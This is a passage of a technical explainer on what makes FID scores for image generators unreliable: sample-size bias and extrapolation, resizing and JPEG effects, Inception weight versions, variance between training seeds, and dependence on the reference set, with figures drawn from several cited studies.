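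A single other direction, running from proteins with many irregular loops to more idealised ones, accounted for 66%. The generated proteins lay far towards the idealised end. This description of the direction is approximate, because the best combination of known structural properties had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with it. The direction also overlaps somewhat with helix content, so it may include part of the penalty that helix-rich proteins receive for lacking beta sheets. Even so, a generator could probably lower its Protein FID a good deal by adding irregular loops, without learning to make beta sheets.

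## What else moves the score besides the model?

Even with the same feature extractor, an FID can change with the number of images, the software that resizes and saves them, the random seeds of the training run and the choice of reference set, sometimes by more than the improvements that papers report.

### The number of images

FID compares means and covariances estimated from a finite sample, and errors in those estimates raise the score on average. Take a single feature whose mean is 0 for real images and 1 for generated ones, so that it contributes 1 to the distance. If the estimate of the generated mean is off by 0.5, it is as likely to come out at 1.5 as at 0.5. The contribution is then 2.25 or 0.25, which averages 1.25. For n generated images, with the real mean known exactly,

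$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g}{n}$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the estimated mean.

Errors in the estimated covariance also raise the score, and with long embeddings they matter much more than errors in the mean. Suppose the real and generated embeddings both consist of d independent standard normal numbers, so the true distance is 0. With n images, errors in the mean add d/n to the score, and errors in the covariance add about d²/(4n). For 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the mean adds 0.04 and the covariance adds 21. The bias of an actual FID also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, but it is far smaller because Inception features vary much less than standard normal numbers.

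*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) proves that for Gaussians the bias is of order d²/n, while the variance is of order d/n + d²/n². The random scatter is therefore much smaller than the bias, so repeating the measurement with fresh images gives nearly the same wrong value.

The bias wouldn't affect rankings if it were the same for every generator, but it isn't. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, write the expected score for n images as

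$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_n] = \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

where K depends on the generator. The formula for the mean gives one reason: a generator with less variety has a smaller Σ_g, and so a smaller bias. Giving every generator 50,000 images doesn't remove this advantage. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical design and plotted their FIDs against 1/n. The two lines crossed, so which GAN had the better score depended on how many images went into it.

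The same straight line offers a way out:

1. Generate 50,000 images and embed them.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at regular intervals from 5,000 to 50,000, and draw a random subset of the embeddings for each.
3. Compute the FID of each subset against the same real statistics.
4. Fit a straight line to these FIDs as a function of 1/n, and take its value at 1/n = 0.

A line in 1/n, where n is the number of images per set, fits Chen's FIDs between sets of real CIFAR-10 images well. The true distance between these sets is 0, but the FID is 24.3 at n = 2,000 and 1.99 at n = 25,000. The line through those two points has a slope of about 48,500 and reaches 0.05 at 1/n = 0. At n = 2,500 it gives about 19.5, which matches the value Chen reports. Two sets of 50,000 real images would still score about 1 against each other on this line.

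Chong and Forsyth tested the extrapolation on several GANs by predicting the FID for 100,000 images from a pool of 50,000, repeating this 50 times for each GAN. The predictions were close to the measured values. The extrapolation to infinitely many images can't be checked this way, because there is no measured value to compare it with. Mikołaj Bińkowski and colleagues had shown that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution, so some error of order 1/n² or smaller remains.

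The scatter of the individual FIDs limits the accuracy of the line fitted to them. Chong and Forsyth reduced this scatter by feeding the generators Sobol points, which fill the space of input noise more evenly than random draws. Over 50 repetitions with BigGAN, the standard deviation of the 50,000-image FID fell from 0.056 to 0.042.

The Inception Score has the opposite bias. It is higher when the predicted classes are more varied, and a small sample tends to look less varied than the distribution it came from, so the score is too low on average. Fitting a straight line in 1/n and extrapolating to infinite n corrects this bias as well.

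Chong and Forsyth advise researchers never to compare generators at a finite sample size. This is sound advice when the generators' FIDs differ by a few tenths, but it seems too strict when they differ by several points, since the bias at 50,000 images is probably around 1 or less.

Newer estimators need fewer images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* extends linear extrapolation to higher orders, and on ImageNet its second-order version was about as accurate with 10,000 images as linear extrapolation was with 50,000. Another option is to replace FID with KID, which is unbiased by construction, or MIND, which needs fewer images than FID.

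### Resizing and compression

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so an FID program has to resize images before embedding them. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that popular programs shrank images badly.

When a picture shrinks by a factor of eight, each new pixel should be a weighted average over a window that covers all the old pixels it replaces. The resizing functions in the usual TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID kept the window at a fixed size, so they used only two of every eight pixels in each row. A white line one pixel wide on a black background then vanishes if it falls on a skipped pixel and comes out at half brightness if it doesn't. The Python image library PIL widens its window with the shrinking factor, so the line always leaves a faint trace. This mostly avoids aliasing, the false patterns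 that come from skipping pixels.

Parmar and colleagues used five methods to shrink real face photographs and StyleGAN2 faces from 1,024 pixels a side to 299. The table gives three FIDs for each method. In the first column, both sets contain the same real photographs, so any value above 0 comes from the resizing alone.

| Method | Real faces, against the same faces shrunk with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 faces, against real faces shrunk with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 faces against real faces, both shrunk with this method |
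|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Keep one pixel, skip the rest | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The middle column is the dangerous case, where someone downloads ready-made statistics for the real images and processes the generated ones with a different library. The same generator then scores 7.45 instead of 2.98.

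In the last column, where both sets go through the same function, the error is much smaller, and the worst resizing method gives the best score. Parmar and colleagues suggest this is because careful resizing keeps details in which the generated faces differ from real ones. That is plausible, though a lower score alone can't prove it. The choice of resizing function can also change which model scores best, as it sometimes did when they compared checkpoints of an image-translation model and versions of StyleGAN2 trained on only 2,000 faces.

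Images of 256 by 256 pixels, the usual size on ImageNet, have to be enlarged before they enter the network, so this step doesn't cause aliasing. But aliasing can occur earlier, when the original photographs are shrunk to 256 pixels to make the training set. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces shrunk to that size in four ways, three times each. The average FID was 6.21 with PIL bicubic and between 4.82 and 5.13 with the three methods that skip pixels. The models had different targets, so the lower scores don't mean that those models are better generators. They suggest that a training set with more of its detail intact is harder to imitate.

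JPEG compression can matter even more. It discards fine detail that people hardly notice, but when Parmar and colleagues saved real 256-pixel faces as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default, the FID against the uncompressed originals was 21. StyleGAN2's FID on faces is about 3, so by this measure the compressed photographs are much further from the originals than the generated faces are. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed FID by less than 0.01.

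Compression can also improve the score. The church photographs in LSUN, another standard collection, came as JPEGs at quality 75, and a StyleGAN2 model trained on them had an FID of 4.00. Saving the model's output as JPEGs at quality 87 lowered the FID to 3.48, apparently because the model had learned only some of the JPEG artefacts and compression added the missing ones.

### Which copy of Inception-v3?

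Inception-v3 has more than one set of trained weights. According to pytorch-fid's page *FID Inception weights*, the original FID program used a file dated December 2015, whereas the model that comes with PyTorch uses one from March 2016. The two networks also differ slightly in structure, according to the documentation of pyiqa, a toolbox of image-quality scores. A researcher who loads PyTorch's default Inception-v3 and applies the Fréchet formula therefore gets a number that isn't comparable with published FIDs.

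The standard tools have largely solved this problem. pytorch-fid uses a converted copy of the original weights, and in its developers' test on LSUN its score differed from the original program's by 0.08 (0.09%). They attribute the difference to image interpolation and software libraries. torch-fidelity also reproduces TensorFlow's resizing, exactly on a CPU and almost exactly on a graphics card. This makes its scores consistent with older papers, but it also preserves the aliasing.

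Parmar's group released its own program, which offers a choice. cleanfid's *FID calculation in PyTorch with proper image resizing and quantization steps* lists a "clean" mode and two "legacy" modes that imitate the TensorFlow and PyTorch programs, along with ready-made statistics for common datasets in each mode. A comparison in CleanFID's *standardise the FID* gives these scores:

| Model | Task | Legacy FID | Clean FID |
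|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Faces, 1,024 pixels | 2.85 | 3.08 |
| StyleGAN | Faces, 1,024 pixels | 4.44 | 4.82 |
| MSG-GAN | Faces, 1,024 pixels | 6.09 | 6.58 |
| CycleGAN | Turning horses into zebras | 77.20 | 75.17 |
| CUT | Turning horses into zebras | 45.51 | 43.71 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. But the clean score is higher on faces and lower on zebras, so no fixed correction converts one score into the other. FIDs are comparable only if the same program computed them in the same mode.

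### Random seeds

Even with the images and software fixed, training the same model again gives a different score. Dufour and colleagues measured this on several hundred SiT networks, transformers that learn to turn noise into ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. In the main experiment, they trained the second-smallest size 25 times with the same recipe and different random seeds. They generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network and computed an FID for each set, 250 in total.

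The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Their average, 34.74, is poor because the networks were fairly small and ran without classifier-free guidance. Redrawing the images from one network gave a standard deviation of 0.137, while the standard deviation between networks was 0.438, or 3.2 times as large. Many papers draw several sets of images from one trained model and report the spread as an error bar, which leaves out the larger variation between networks.

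A training run uses random numbers for the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the noise that the method adds to the images at every step. To separate their effects, Dufour and colleagues varied one while holding the other two fixed.

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Noise during training | 0.336 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 |
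| Order of the training images | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences between graphics cards | 0.047 |

The separate effects overlap. If they were independent, their combined standard deviation would be about 0.50 instead of 0.438. In the last row, the networks' weights still ended up about 5% to 6% apart, but FID hardly changed. Two networks can therefore differ a good deal in their weights and still generate nearly the same distribution of images.

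Larger models and longer training didn't make the scores more repeatable. Across four model sizes and checkpoints from 200,000 to 2 million training steps, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.74% to 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the luckiest run reached the same FID after 1 million steps as the unluckiest did after 2 million. If a paper claims up to twice as fast training based on one run, the speedup could be due to a lucky seed.

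From the median, Dufour and colleagues derive a 95% margin of error for the average FID F of N training runs:

$$\pm\, 1.96 \times 0.013 \times \frac{F}{\sqrt N} \approx \pm\frac{0.0254\,F}{\sqrt N}$$

For a single run with an FID of 15, the uncertainty is ±0.38. They say that 25 runs are needed to bring it below ±0.1, though their formula gives 15. Their project page has a calculator that works out the uncertainty for any FID.

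Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% between two models' scores as inconclusive, though elsewhere in the paper they give 1.3%, and also 3% to 4%. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 1.3% × √2, or about 1.8%. By chance alone, two such runs would differ by more than 1.3% nearly half the time, by more than 2% in about 28% of cases, and by more than 3.6% in 5%. So 2% works as a quick filter, but a gap between two single runs should be nearer 4% before it counts as evidence.

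Guidance changes these figures. For each pair of network and sampling seed, Dufour and colleagues searched for the guidance strength that gave the lowest FID. Each search took about 14 FID computations. The average FID fell to 7.42 and the relative spread to 0.67%. With that spread, a 2% gap between two runs would be reasonably good evidence of a real difference. But the tuning changed which networks looked best. The rank correlation between their scores with and without guidance was 0.73, and 8 of the 25 networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

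With DINOv2 features, retraining the model moved the Fréchet distance 4.8 times as much as redrawing images did, although the relative spread was smaller (0.86%). With Inception features, the two effects were about equal for precision, density and coverage, but redrawing images moved recall more than three times as much as retraining did. Recall uses balls around the generated images, so every new sample changes the region they cover.

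All these measurements come from one model family on one dataset, and Dufour and colleagues call their 1.3% a calibration target for that combination, not a universal constant. The best ImageNet generators now have FIDs near or below 1, far below any in the experiment. At an FID of 1, a 4% gap would be 0.04, but nobody has measured whether the relative spread stays the same there. Luck also lowers the published score when a team computes FID at many points in training and reports the lowest, as Xu and Wang did.

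### When better pictures score worse

The choice of reference set can determine whether a change to a generator raises or lowers FID. Extra sampling steps improved Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward but worsened its FID against the COCO photographs. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* reports the same pattern for stronger guidance.

The guidance result is less surprising, because guidance reduces variety and FID is supposed to penalise that. Extra sampling steps mainly reduce the numerical error in each picture, so they should help on both counts.

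Lee and Kim traced about two thirds of the increase in FID to a single direction in feature space, towards simple compositions. The next two directions accounted for only 3% and 2%. The contributions of the top 440 or so directions together rose by 1.62 times the total increase, while those of the remaining 1,600 fell, partly offsetting the rise. So extra steps reduced the distance in most directions, but the drift towards simple compositions outweighed the reduction.

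Simplicity alone, measured separately using photographs that CLIP had sorted by it, accounted for about two fifths of the increase. The rest of the top direction's share comes from whatever else that direction contains. The top direction is much the same in DINOv2 features at 50 steps, but the paper doesn't repeat the 15-to-50-step analysis with those features, so it is less certain that the increase there has the same cause.

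The same drift can improve the score if the reference photographs are different. Suppose simplicity were a single number, and the generated pictures moved from 0.58 to 0.69. If the reference photographs averaged 0, the squared gap would grow from 0.34 to 0.48. If they averaged 1, as portraits with one centred face might, it would shrink from 0.18 to 0.10.

Lee and Kim saw this pattern when they repeated the experiment with six reference sets, generating pictures from each set's own captions. Extra steps moved the average embedding of the generated pictures in a similar direction every time (the cosine similarity between any two movements was 0.52 to 0.88). On two collections of faces, this moved the pictures closer to the photographs, and FID improved. On COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, it moved them further away, and FID got worse. On MJHQ, a set of images chosen for their looks, the two effects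 cancelled and FID hardly changed.

### Can the shape of the reference set predict the sign?

An earlier study of the same six sets looked for a property of the reference images that would predict which way FID moves. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, describe each set by two numbers. (Yunghee Lee is an author of both papers.) The first is density, the average of −log d over the reference images, where d is the distance from an image's embedding to its 80th nearest neighbour. It is higher when the embeddings lie close together. The second is effective rank, which measures how many directions the embeddings spread over:

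$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Here p_k is the k-th singular value of the centred feature matrix, divided by the sum of all the singular values. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. Shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.8, because one direction has a larger share than the others.

For every reference set, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated pictures at eight settings from 15 to 50 steps. Precision and recall were also computed, along with how much of the variation in FID across the eight settings each accounted for on its own.

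| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps | Variation explained by precision | Variation explained by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | −2.36 | 1,220 | Improves | 95% | 0% |
| FFHQ (faces) | −2.48 | 1,243 | Improves | 99% | 67% |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | Worsens | 68% | 83% |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | Worsens | 69% | 95% |
| MJHQ-30K | −2.74 | 1,341 | Little change | 73% | 3% |
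| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 | Worsens | 31% | 85% |

Density accounted for 71% of the differences between the reference sets in how FID responded to extra steps, and effective rank for 66%. Both relationships were statistically significant, held when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID, and were stronger with DINOv2 features (83% and 84%). This is good evidence that the effect of the reference set isn't specific to Inception-v3 or the Fréchet formula.

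The study is weaker evidence that density or effective rank is the cause. The two face sets are the densest, have the lowest effective ranks, and are the only ones on which FID improved. Among the other four, neither measure predicts the result. MJHQ, where FID stayed almost level, is less dense than COCO and ImageNet, where FID got worse, and has the same effective rank as Flickr30K. The study may therefore have found mostly a difference between faces and everything else. The prompts also changed with the reference set, so the generated pictures differed.

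The position of the reference photographs relative to the drift seems a more direct explanation than their spread. It also accounts for MJHQ, but only after the drift has been measured, so researchers can't use it to predict the effect of a new reference set.

The last two columns of the table fit Lee and Pak's view that FID mostly follows fidelity on narrow datasets and variety on broad ones. But precision also accounts for more than two thirds of the variation on ImageNet and COCO. Many quantities change steadily as the number of steps increases, so a quantity can account for a high percentage of the variation over eight settings without being directly linked to FID.

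Lee and Pak recommend using FID with concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, or reporting density and effective rank next to the score when the reference set is broad. Reporting the two numbers takes little effort. Switching to faces would be a poor solution for a general-purpose image model, since a good FID on portraits is little evidence of how well it draws street scenes. Choosing a reference set because FID agrees with ImageReward on it would also be circular, since ImageReward is itself a trained network and may score simple compositions higher for reasons that have little to do with how well a picture is made.
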